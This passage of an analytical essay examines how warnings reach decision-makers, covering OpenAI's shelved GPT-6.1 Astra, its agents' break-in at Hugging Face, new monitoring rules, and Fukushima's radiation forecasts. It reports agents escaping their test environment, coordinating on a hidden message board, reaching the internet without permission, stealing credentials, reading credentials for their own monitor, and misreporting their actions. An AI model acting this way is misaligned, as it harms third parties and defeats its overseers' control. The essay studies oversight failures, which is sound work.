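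OpenAI hasn't published the bar. It could be a fixed maximum rate of deception, or a rule that each model must be at least as honest as the last. The second rule would prevent a decline in honesty but still allow a new model that was as deceptive as the old one. Jain said the bar was particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, which leaves open how much deception it accepts in models that only its own staff use. The decision stopped this version's launch, but the company kept the underlying model for more training.

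OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved in tests, before any customer had used it. This is the best public evidence that the company kept its 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It had commercial reasons to go ahead, since its developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic had released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day.

OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be cautious that week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got past its internet filters. Releasing a model known to exceed its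 authority would have been hard to defend. OpenAI also had another model to offer. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that it released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. The test results gave OpenAI a reason to stop, but they might not have been enough if the company had faced less scrutiny and had no other model to release.

### Which parts of the decision link were in place

The table compares the three decisions on the five parts of a decision link. The entries for GPT-6 Astra come mostly from OpenAI's framework, so they show who was supposed to act.

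| Part | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | Undisclosed, though the doubts reached those deciding | Present: the Safety Advisory Group | Undisclosed |
| Threshold | Absent for flattery | Present: the Critical cyber level | Present, but its level is undisclosed |
| Decision authority | Existed, but the holder is undisclosed | Present: the chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can reverse | Existed, but who used it is undisclosed |
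| Deadline | Undisclosed | No fixed deadline in the framework | Undisclosed |
| Default action and override rule | Undisclosed; the testers' doubts did not hold up the launch | Default present: no release without sufficient safeguards. No duty to give written reasons for an override | Undisclosed |

The missing deadline probably mattered little for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's rule for Critical models doesn't need one. The hold begins when a model reaches the threshold and lasts until the safeguards are sufficient, so a slow evaluation prolongs the hold.

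The framework doesn't identify who examined GPT-6.1 Astra's results. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee could therefore have stopped Astra, but this doesn't show whether it considered doing so. Jain publicly explained the decision on Astra but may not have made it.

Three cases are too few to show why the decisions differed. Astra's threshold may have made the difference, since the GPT-4o update had none for flattery. The higher stakes may also have mattered, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is more alarming than one that flatters users too much. Another possible reason is that by 2026 OpenAI had already been embarrassed by having to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

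In June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a tip from another company. The government had the authority to do this and used it quickly, but no published threshold called for the order. A different company with a similar finding couldn't have predicted whether anyone would act on it.

### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Few people are likely to have seen as many test results and the launches that followed them. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he isn't a programmer or data scientist, and that his job was to explain technical work to outsiders. His account is therefore better evidence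 of what OpenAI did with its test results than of whether the tests were sound.

He told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them, as Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports. He also objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thinks this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they grow as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing that the time for trial and error has passed.

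In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the approach had worked well for chatbots but not for agents that take actions in the world. The GPT-4o case supports him on both points. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and could restore the old version, although some users may already have acted on bad advice. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, restoring the old version won't undo the break-in.

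Robinson's other claims concern culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him on the company's "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. In a passage of his essay that thezvi reproduces, he writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. These claims could be true even of a company that followed its rules at every launch, so comparing test results with decisions can't confirm or refute them.

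He wants AI companies to run more like airports and nuclear plants, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other checks would catch the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that OpenAI and other laboratories have far less redundancy. In a launch process, redundancy would mean at least two independent checks, each able to hold a release. OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about GPT-4o, but a warning from one couldn't hold the release if the other two looked good.

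OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson added that the company was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly agreed that safety engineering practices from other fields weren't well enough established in AI, and said that practices adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. A colleague who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as a great success, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale up much further, developers learned this through iterative deployment.

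Robinson's first claim and OpenAI's reply are compatible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after warning about it, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That release doesn't prove that anyone ignored the warning, because the framework allows a release if the safeguards are good enough. The dispute is over whether they were good enough. A clear case of an ignored result would be a launch after the Safety Advisory Group had recommended waiting. The press reports of Robinson's criticism cite incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but no such launch.

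Robinson also writes that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework. If he thinks the company still takes too little care, that is a reason to doubt that better wording alone would help. It is weaker evidence that the company's culture is at fault, since he may find it easier to blame how colleagues applied the rules than the rules he wrote.

### Launches that never become public cases

OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o became public because users noticed that the model was flattering them. OpenAI chose to announce the other two decisions, which were to restrict GPT-6 Astra and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company releases a model against a warning and nothing visibly goes wrong, users have nothing to complain about and the company has no reason to disclose the warning.

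Suppose two companies each receive 100 warnings before launches. The first heeds 20 and tends to announce when it does, while the second heeds 80 and rarely mentions it. When either company ignores a warning and launches, the launch causes visible harm one time in ten, and outsiders then learn about the warning.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings heeded | 20 | 80 |
| Heeded and announced | 12 | 1 |
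| Warnings ignored | 80 | 20 |
| Ignored, with visible harm | 8 | 2 |
| Heeded, as a share of public cases | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Heeded, as a share of all warnings | 20% | 80% |

The first company heeds a quarter as many warnings as the second, but the public cases make it look almost twice as responsive. Which cases become public can therefore make a company look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's results changed the outcome in two of three known cases, but those cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens overall.

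Most flaws that companies knowingly ship will cause no scandal, so the missing cases include the ones that most worry Miles Brundage, who says he regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Brundage accepts that some things can only be learned from experience. He objects to companies shipping products with known flaws, because this speeds up shipping without teaching them anything new.

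System cards reduce the problem because they can disclose bad results whether or not harm follows. A researcher could list the bad results in the 12 reports Robinson oversaw and check whether OpenAI restricted or delayed each model. But OpenAI chooses which tests to report, and in 2025 it said it published system cards for "big new launches". The GPT-4o update was a smaller release, and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes were too thin. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, so it had no launch for a system card to accompany, and the public knows its results mainly from what Jain told reporters.

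Some harms are also much easier to notice than others. Anyone could see that GPT-4o was flattering users, and people posted examples within days. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done. If OpenAI had released it anyway, many users would have believed its reports, and the test results might never have become public.

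## Alerts from running AI systems and who acted on them

A release committee can wait for test results before deciding, but a system that is already running keeps going while staff work out what an alert means. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier, and the company has since published enough dates to trace who knew what and what they decided.

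### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and, for many tasks, without internet access. From May, some of them left notes for one another on an internal file server, and some got online. The break-in happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

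| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident still didn't know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
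| 5 July | After the file server crashed, an alert led responders to signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
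| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running at all |
| 23–29 July | Staff tracked down the remaining copies of the models involved | They shut down the model family by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found one more running copy on 29 July |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it at the time. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI found out well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any when asked. OpenAI's own dates support the report's main point, since the break-in ended a week before the company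 discovered that its agents were responsible.

By 19 July the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and that activity set off that day's alert, which wasn't about Hugging Face either. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned what had happened only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, told a conference in August that staff hadn't realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

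OpenAI took days to stop the agents after deciding to do so. In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the file server that the agents had used for messages, but the last copy of the model ran until 29 July. Someone with full authority to shut down a model may still not know everywhere it is running. OpenAI says it is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent.

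### Warnings that staff saw but did not escalate

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were getting online, though Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, attribute this knowledge to the company. The team saw the message board in May, and responders traced an alert to it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

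The failure on 27 June was in the link between detection and decision. The security tool worked, and responders investigated and correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. But OpenAI had no threshold at which agents' unauthorised behaviour required a pause or a call to someone more senior. The run would continue unless someone found a reason to stop it, and that decision fell to whoever was on call that Saturday.

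The on-call staff had some grounds for their response. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a responder might expect them to set off security alarms. Stopping an evaluation at every alarm would leave very little evaluated, and colleagues would complain. It's also easy to see in hindsight that this alert mattered, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

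Still, stopping one run costs much less than a break-in at another company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day's pause would have cost OpenAI $50,000 and a break-in would have cost it $10 million in damage, legal trouble and delayed research. Under the cost-loss rule, a pause that prevented the break-in would have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 1 in 200. The responders already knew that agents were communicating outside their permitted channels and using the file server to move through the network. It is hard to see how they could have put the risk much below 1 in 200.

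A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, though, because OpenAI did pause its cyber evaluations just over a week later and the agents still got out. After the file server crashed, responders treated the problem as a security flaw in the server, fixed it competently and reported it to the server software's developer. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again and had rebuilt their message board. The leaders who approved the fixes didn't know what the team had seen in May, so they didn't ask why the agents kept attacking the software.

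The decision to restart the run may therefore have mattered more than the decision not to stop it. A pause gives people time to collect what others in the company know, but someone has to be responsible for doing so before the run resumes. OpenAI now plans to specify who can approve a restart as well as who can order a stop.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed transcripts of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The warnings in May and June fell outside that period, so the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. Legal investigations may add to it. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says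 earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning also didn't cover the evaluations from which the agents broke into Hugging Face. Before the incident, the monitors covered many of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, in which capable models had access to tools and sensitive systems.

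Ordinary security tools raised the alerts in June and July. They could show that something was scanning the network, but an agent might do that as part of its exercise or an escape. The agents' written reasoning revealed far more. One agent considering the attack on Hugging Face wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A responder who had read that could have decided much more easily whether to stop the run.

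The gap in monitoring and the failure to escalate made each other worse, because weak evidence is easier to dismiss, but they need different remedies. If OpenAI had only extended its monitors to the evaluations, a clearer alert could still have gone to an on-call responder who had no rule about when to stop. If it had only fixed the escalation rules, leaders would have heard in May that agents were getting online, but nobody would have been watching the agents' reasoning when they attacked Hugging Face.

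Some critics think OpenAI should have closed the gap after the early warnings. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says the security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the file server but didn't add monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did respond to the warning by blocking the known route and restricting what agents could ask of the server. But Williams is right that the company had good reason to expect another attempt and set up nothing that would have caught it.

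Even a monitor with full coverage can fail if the system it watches can interfere with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets the agents read inside OpenAI's network included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. The tool still raised the alert of 19 July. If an agent had switched it off first, responders would have received no alert, just as they would if nothing were wrong. A rule that runs must stop when their monitor stops would let responders tell the difference.

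### The employees who asked for more monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to launch on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

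OpenAI executives read and answered these employees' warning, despite the headline about OpenAI ignoring them. The executives had authority over testing and put the schedule first. Unlike the warning in May, which never reached the right people, this case is closer to Betts's cases of leaders who hear a warning and dismiss it. A better channel would not have changed anything, because the warning had already reached the executives.

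It could also count as accepting a risk, if the executives understood the risk. The newspaper's description of their reply suggests that they weighed the downsides of delay, but it doesn't show whether they considered what an unmonitored agent might do. If they had been required to write down their reasons for leaving the evaluations unmonitored, and to set an expiry date for the decision, they would have had to say how capable they thought the models were and reconsider when the models improved.

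The evidence for this exchange is fairly good, because reporters saw messages and interviewed the employees. But the employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, and that it recognised "a need to move faster" in improving security. The article doesn't report that he disputed the e-mails.

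According to the same article, employees say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't closely involved. If so, Altman, who has the final say over releases under OpenAI's framework, had little part in deciding how safely to run the tests. The framework's chain of review also had no obvious place for an e-mail about unmonitored evaluations.

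OpenAI staff raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. The concerns included theft of information about OpenAI's technology by outsiders such as foreign governments, so they don't show that anyone foresaw an escape by the company's own agents. But they suggest that the reply to the two e-mails was not an isolated lapse by busy people.

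### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a new rule for responding to its monitors. Detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more sophisticated automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning.

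For the most serious alerts, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

| Part of the decision link | What the rule provides | What was still unsettled in August |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The safety, security and research teams, paged at any hour | Which other teams must join the response |
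| Threshold | A likely violation of a critical security boundary | How to grade other kinds of misbehaviour |
| Decision authority | People who are paged can end the experiment | Who makes the larger decisions, such as isolating systems or approving a restart |
| Deadline | 30 minutes after the page | How soon software should step in if nobody answers |
| Default action | Pause, unless the teams can show that the alert is false | Software that stops the run without a person |

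The new rule's most important change is that on-call staff must show that nothing is wrong to keep a run going. On 27 June, they needed a reason to stop the run. They could not have met the new requirement that day, because they had already traced the alert to real agents using a real message board. Any doubt remaining after half an hour would also have counted in favour of a pause.

However, the rule might not have applied, because it covers alerts from the new monitors and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. Somebody would also have had to grade network scanning as a likely violation of a critical boundary. OpenAI is writing a separate set of triggers for security signals and for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents. IANS similarly advises companies to decide in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and to isolate the agent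 before investigating further.

The rule also doesn't stop the activity automatically. OpenAI says it *expects* the teams to pause it, so a person still has to act, and the run continues if nobody answers the page. OpenAI said in August that it was working on software to end evaluations when people don't respond, and that it eventually aimed to have fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

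Half an hour is a quick response for a person, but an agent can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's systems to disclose internal credentials, and within 26 minutes they had posted credentials to their message board for other agents to use. If OpenAI met both its 30-minute targets, an hour could pass between the system detecting something and a person pausing the run. That would have been soon enough to prevent most of the damage, since the agents took most of a day to extend their control across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. But it would have been too late to protect those first credentials, unless the alert had come while the agents were still inside OpenAI's network.

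OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools. Models less capable than Sol can still run without it, so the rule depends on OpenAI correctly judging which models are capable enough to be dangerous, a judgment it got wrong in July.

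If false alarms are common, people may become quick to judge alerts "conclusively" false. OpenAI could guard against this by recording how each alert was resolved and having someone outside the research teams check a sample of those judged false.

OpenAI describes a monitor it has tried with users of one of its models. The monitor can pause a session by itself and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. That decision belongs to someone who wants the task finished and may not be the person the model was about to hurt.

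### A replay and a live alert

OpenAI reports two pieces of evidence that its new monitoring works. In the first, the company ran recorded activity from July through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. With that much warning, even a slow response could have prevented the break-in.

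No outside group has checked the replay, and it may overstate how well the system works. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the replay used those improved monitors, it tested them on an incident that had already been used to improve them. A system tuned to catch agents that leave notes on a file server may miss agents that do something new.

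In OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first got Hugging Face to disclose internal data about 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after that first access would have given about three days' warning. A warning of little more than 30 hours suggests that OpenAI counted the escape from a later point, perhaps the night of 9 July, when another agent got past the company's network controls. In that case, agents would have been going online for roughly two days before the alert.

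A replay also can't show what people would have done in response to an alert. It can establish that an alert would have gone off, but one went off on 27 June too. And a replay of one disaster doesn't show how many false alarms the same system would have raised in an ordinary week.

The second piece of evidence is a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. That is much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents had done. But these times also come from OpenAI without an independent check, and they only cover the period before the review began, so they don't show how quickly anyone stopped the model.

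They also describe an escape that the system caught. The New York Times reports that a retrospective review found other unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. An 18-minute response time means little unless we know how many escapes never produced an alert. OpenAI would need to publish both numbers and the dates of the missed cases before anyone could tell whether the new monitors missed them or were not yet running.

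OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models and began an extensive review of their unexpected behaviour. It had reacted far less strongly to the alerts in May, June and early July. Fortune (2026) had described the two-week pause in August as the first time OpenAI paused any AI development over safety concerns, so this was the second such pause in about two months.

The September pause is good evidence that a monitor's alert, and the review that followed it, can affect a major decision at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence for the 30-minute rule, because executives did much more than the rule required, which was to pause only the activity that set off the alert. They were also under the same outside scrutiny as when they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days later.

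### The Tumbler Ridge account

At Hugging Face, the people who missed or dismissed the warnings had the power to stop the agents. A company can close a dangerous user's account, but only the police or other public authorities can intervene in the person's life.

OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account and banned it in June 2025, but didn't refer it to the police. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

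OpenAI's monitoring caught the account's activity, and the company acted on the warning. It judged the activity serious enough for a ban but not for a referral, so it did not tell the police. A ban does much more to protect the company's service from a user than to protect other people. It also stops the company from seeing what that user writes, unless they open another account.

The privacy argument for a high referral threshold is serious. People write to chatbots about violent novels, abuse they have suffered, and thoughts that frighten them but that they will never act on. A police visit can go badly, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. If users expect a company to report them, those who most need help may stop asking for it or move to a service without monitoring. A company that reports users is also making decisions about their liberty without court supervision.

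As an invented example, suppose that a company confirms violent content in 10,000 accounts in a year, and that five of these users later attack someone. Reporting a harmless user does 1 unit of harm, an attack does 2,000, and the police prevent one in ten of the attacks they are warned about. Reporting a real attacker then prevents 200 units of harm on average, so under the cost-loss rule the company should report a user when the chance of an attack is above 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

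Five of the 10,000 accounts belong to attackers, so the chance that any one account does is 0.05%, and reporting everyone would do more harm than good. But suppose the company's reviewers can pick out the 200 most worrying accounts, and three of the five attackers are among them. The chance in that group is 1.5%, three times the threshold for reporting, so the company should report all 200, even though 197 of the reports would be about people who would not have attacked anyone.

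With these numbers, privacy is a strong enough reason not to report every violent conversation, but not a strong enough reason to leave out the small group that alarms reviewers most. Someone who thinks a needless police visit does five times as much harm would set the threshold at 2.5% and leave the 200 unreported. Whether reporting is justified therefore depends heavily on how the police respond. A referral that leads to a conversation with a trained officer is easier to justify than one that leads to an armed raid.

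A company can also miss attacks that are months away if its rule is to contact the police only about credible and imminent ones. Many people would accept such a rule because it intrudes on few users. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came about eight months after the ban, so staff who applied an imminence test in June 2025 could have correctly concluded that no attack was imminent. To catch cases like this, a company needs a threshold based on how likely and how serious an attack is, whenever it might happen.

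Hindsight can make a referral look more useful than it would have been. The police might have had no legal grounds to act in June, or might have visited and found nothing, and the effect of any intervention might not have lasted the eight months until the shooting. The shooting alone doesn't prove that the threshold for reporting users was too high, since any threshold that avoids reporting harmless users will sometimes miss a dangerous one. To set it well, a company would need to know what became of the users it banned but didn't report, which is hard to learn without further invading their privacy.

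## Fukushima's radiation forecasts and the evacuation orders

The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant left a much fuller public record than the alerts at OpenAI, because several inquiries investigated it. Japan's system for forecasting where radiation would spread was producing maps within two hours of the earthquake. Several government bodies received the maps, but ministers drew the evacuation zones without them.

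### What SPEEDI was built to do

SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, calculates where the wind will carry radioactive material from a damaged plant and how much radiation people there will receive. Chatfield and Reddick, in *Barriers to Predictive Analytics Use for Policy Decision-Making Effectiveness in Turbulent Times*, trace it to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, after which Japanese researchers began designing a warning system. The network was finished in 1986 and cost 11 billion yen, or about $140 million. Chatfield and Reddick put its operating budget at 710 million yen in 2016.

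SPEEDI maps radioactive iodine in the air and dose rates on the ground. It needs data on the weather, the shape of the land and the amount of radioactive material escaping, the last of which comes from a separate network that collects readings from the reactors. The education and science ministry was in charge of SPEEDI, and its terminals were in ministries, prefectural offices and "off-site centres", the bases near nuclear plants from which officials were supposed to manage an accident.

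SPEEDI's formal role was clear as long as all three inputs arrived. The government's emergency manual made its output "basic information when deciding on protective measures such as evacuation of residents", to be weighed together with measured radiation, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023). This came close to requiring officials to consider the forecast before they decided.

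The rules were much weaker for accidents in which the size of the release was unknown. Urabe (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the Initial Response to Nuclear Disaster caused by Fukushima*, explains that the monitoring guidelines at the time advised staff to assume a release of one unit and use the resulting map to plan where to measure radiation. Nobody had settled whether such a map could also guide an evacuation, or who should use SPEEDI if an off-site centre stopped working. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the government Investigation Committee's final report, lists both gaps among the reasons the forecasts were not used.

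### What a forecast can show without release data

A map based on an assumed release can be used to compare places, though it can't show anyone's actual dose. Let *d*(*x*) be the dose rate that the map gives for place *x* if the plant releases one becquerel an hour. If the plant actually releases *Q* becquerels an hour, the dose rate at *x* is *Q* × *d*(*x*). Officials can decide which of two roads, *A* and *B*, is safer without knowing *Q*, because the ratio of the dose rates is *d*(*A*) / *d*(*B*) whatever *Q* is. They do need *Q* to decide whether a town has passed the dose at which people should leave.

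This works only while the wind or the release stays steady. When both change, the dose on a road is the sum of each hour's release multiplied by that hour's map value, and the unknown release amounts no longer cancel when two roads are compared. The comparison then depends on the timing of the release, which the maps don't predict. As an invented example, suppose a northern road has map values of 4 in the first hour and 1 in the second, and a southern road has 1 and then 4. Under a steady release, the doses on the two roads are equal. If the reactor releases nothing in the first hour and then bursts in the second, the dose on the southern road is four times as high.

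The forecasts were therefore more useful on some days than on others. They were most useful when the wind was going to blow in the same direction for many hours, because the timing of the release then hardly mattered.

### The first two days

The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March and cut the plant's outside power. A minute later, a device that relayed reactor readings to the government stopped working. The Investigation Committee's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* traces this partly to a cable that was too short to connect the device to a backup battery. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had discovered the problem in November 2010 but left the battery unconnected. A longer cable would have kept the readings coming for less than two hours, because the battery might have lasted only two hours and the government's own data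 line failed at about 16:40. Radiation did not begin to rise at the plant's boundary until early the next morning.

At 16:00, SPEEDI's operators began hourly runs that assumed a release of one becquerel an hour. The table lists the government's main orders alongside the plume directions those runs predicted, as the Investigation Committee reconstructed them.

| Order | Forecast direction of the plume |
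|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23: evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | Out to sea until 05:00 |
| 12 March, 05:44: evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north in turn by 18:00 |
| 12 March, 18:25: evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then almost entirely out to sea until 10:00 the next day |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west at first, then west to north-west from 13:00 until 02:00 |

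Fukushima's governor had already asked people within 2 km of the plant to leave, a distance the prefecture used in its regular drills. Ministers then met in a small basement room at the prime minister's office and consulted the head of the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, a senior official of the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator, and TEPCO executives. They ordered people within 3 km to evacuate and widened the zone as conditions at the reactors worsened.

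A circular evacuation zone needs no forecast and protects people whichever way the wind turns. This helped on 12 March, when the forecast plume swung from the sea to the north within about six hours. During those hours, TEPCO vented gas from one reactor and the same reactor's building exploded. Anyone who had relied on the morning's map and stayed would have been in danger by mid-afternoon.

Karino Elementary School in the town of Namie lay just outside the 10 km evacuation zone, so the town used it as a gathering point. About 400 people waited there, many of them cooking and eating outdoors, according to an Associated Press investigation. Namie's mayor, Tamotsu Baba, learned about the 10 km zone from television. He sent buses to take some of the evacuees to Tsushima, another part of the town, where about 8,000 residents eventually sheltered. Tsushima also lay in the direction that SPEEDI's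 forecasts had marked as dangerous.

The Associated Press cites a forecast from 03:53 on 12 March that showed the plume drifting over Namie, while the hourly runs from that night showed it going out to sea. Both can be right, because the 03:53 map was one of at least 18 that officials commissioned in the first 24 hours, several of them to judge the danger from venting, and such runs used whatever release time and conditions the official specified. But a mayor who had received both maps would have needed someone to explain the difference.

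### The plume of 15 March

The most serious failure came three days later, when the forecasts were most useful. In the early hours of 15 March, the off-site centre received a 24-hour forecast that doses would rise south of the plant from dawn and north-west of it in the evening. At about 06:00 workers heard an explosion. By 06:51, NISA's emergency centre had a map predicting that iodine would settle in an area stretching north-west over the coming day. At 09:00 an instrument near the plant's main gate read 11,930 microsieverts an hour, the highest so far.

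At 11:00 the government told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. This was good advice, but the government gave it without the forecast that explained it. By then, Namie's mayor had decided to move residents to the city of Nihonmatsu, and Minamisoma, to the north, was helping anyone who wanted to leave. Many people from Minamisoma went to Iitate and Kawamata. The Investigation Committee concluded that people who set out at around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume.

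Karino's principal, Hidenori Arakawa, told the Associated Press about his own earlier journey to Tsushima, saying, "It turns out we were taking the most dangerous route." Masako Mori, an opposition politician, said two other roads would have led away from the high-risk areas.

Nobody knows how much harm this did. In late March officials measured the thyroids of children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found none above the screening level. By the time the Associated Press published its investigation, 340 people in the region had received full-body tests, and none had dangerously high contamination. These results are reassuring for the people tested, but they don't measure how much radioactive material people on the road inhaled on the afternoon of 15 March.

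One group did act on the forecasts that day. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* cites the education ministry's report that staff used the off-site centre's map to send a monitoring team straight to the north-west. That evening a ministry car in Namie measured 330 microsieverts an hour. Under the guidelines, maps based on an assumed release were only for planning measurements, and no such map was used to direct evacuees that day. This is only one instance, and the ministry is describing its own success, but it suggests that staff used the map for monitoring because the written guidelines gave it that purpose.

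### Where the maps stopped

NISA received the hourly maps but didn't pass them to its senior officials, who sat with the ministers who set the evacuation zones. The Investigation Committee found that none of the organisations with the maps used them to discuss evacuation or considered publishing them, because the forecasts were based on an assumed release and didn't show real doses.

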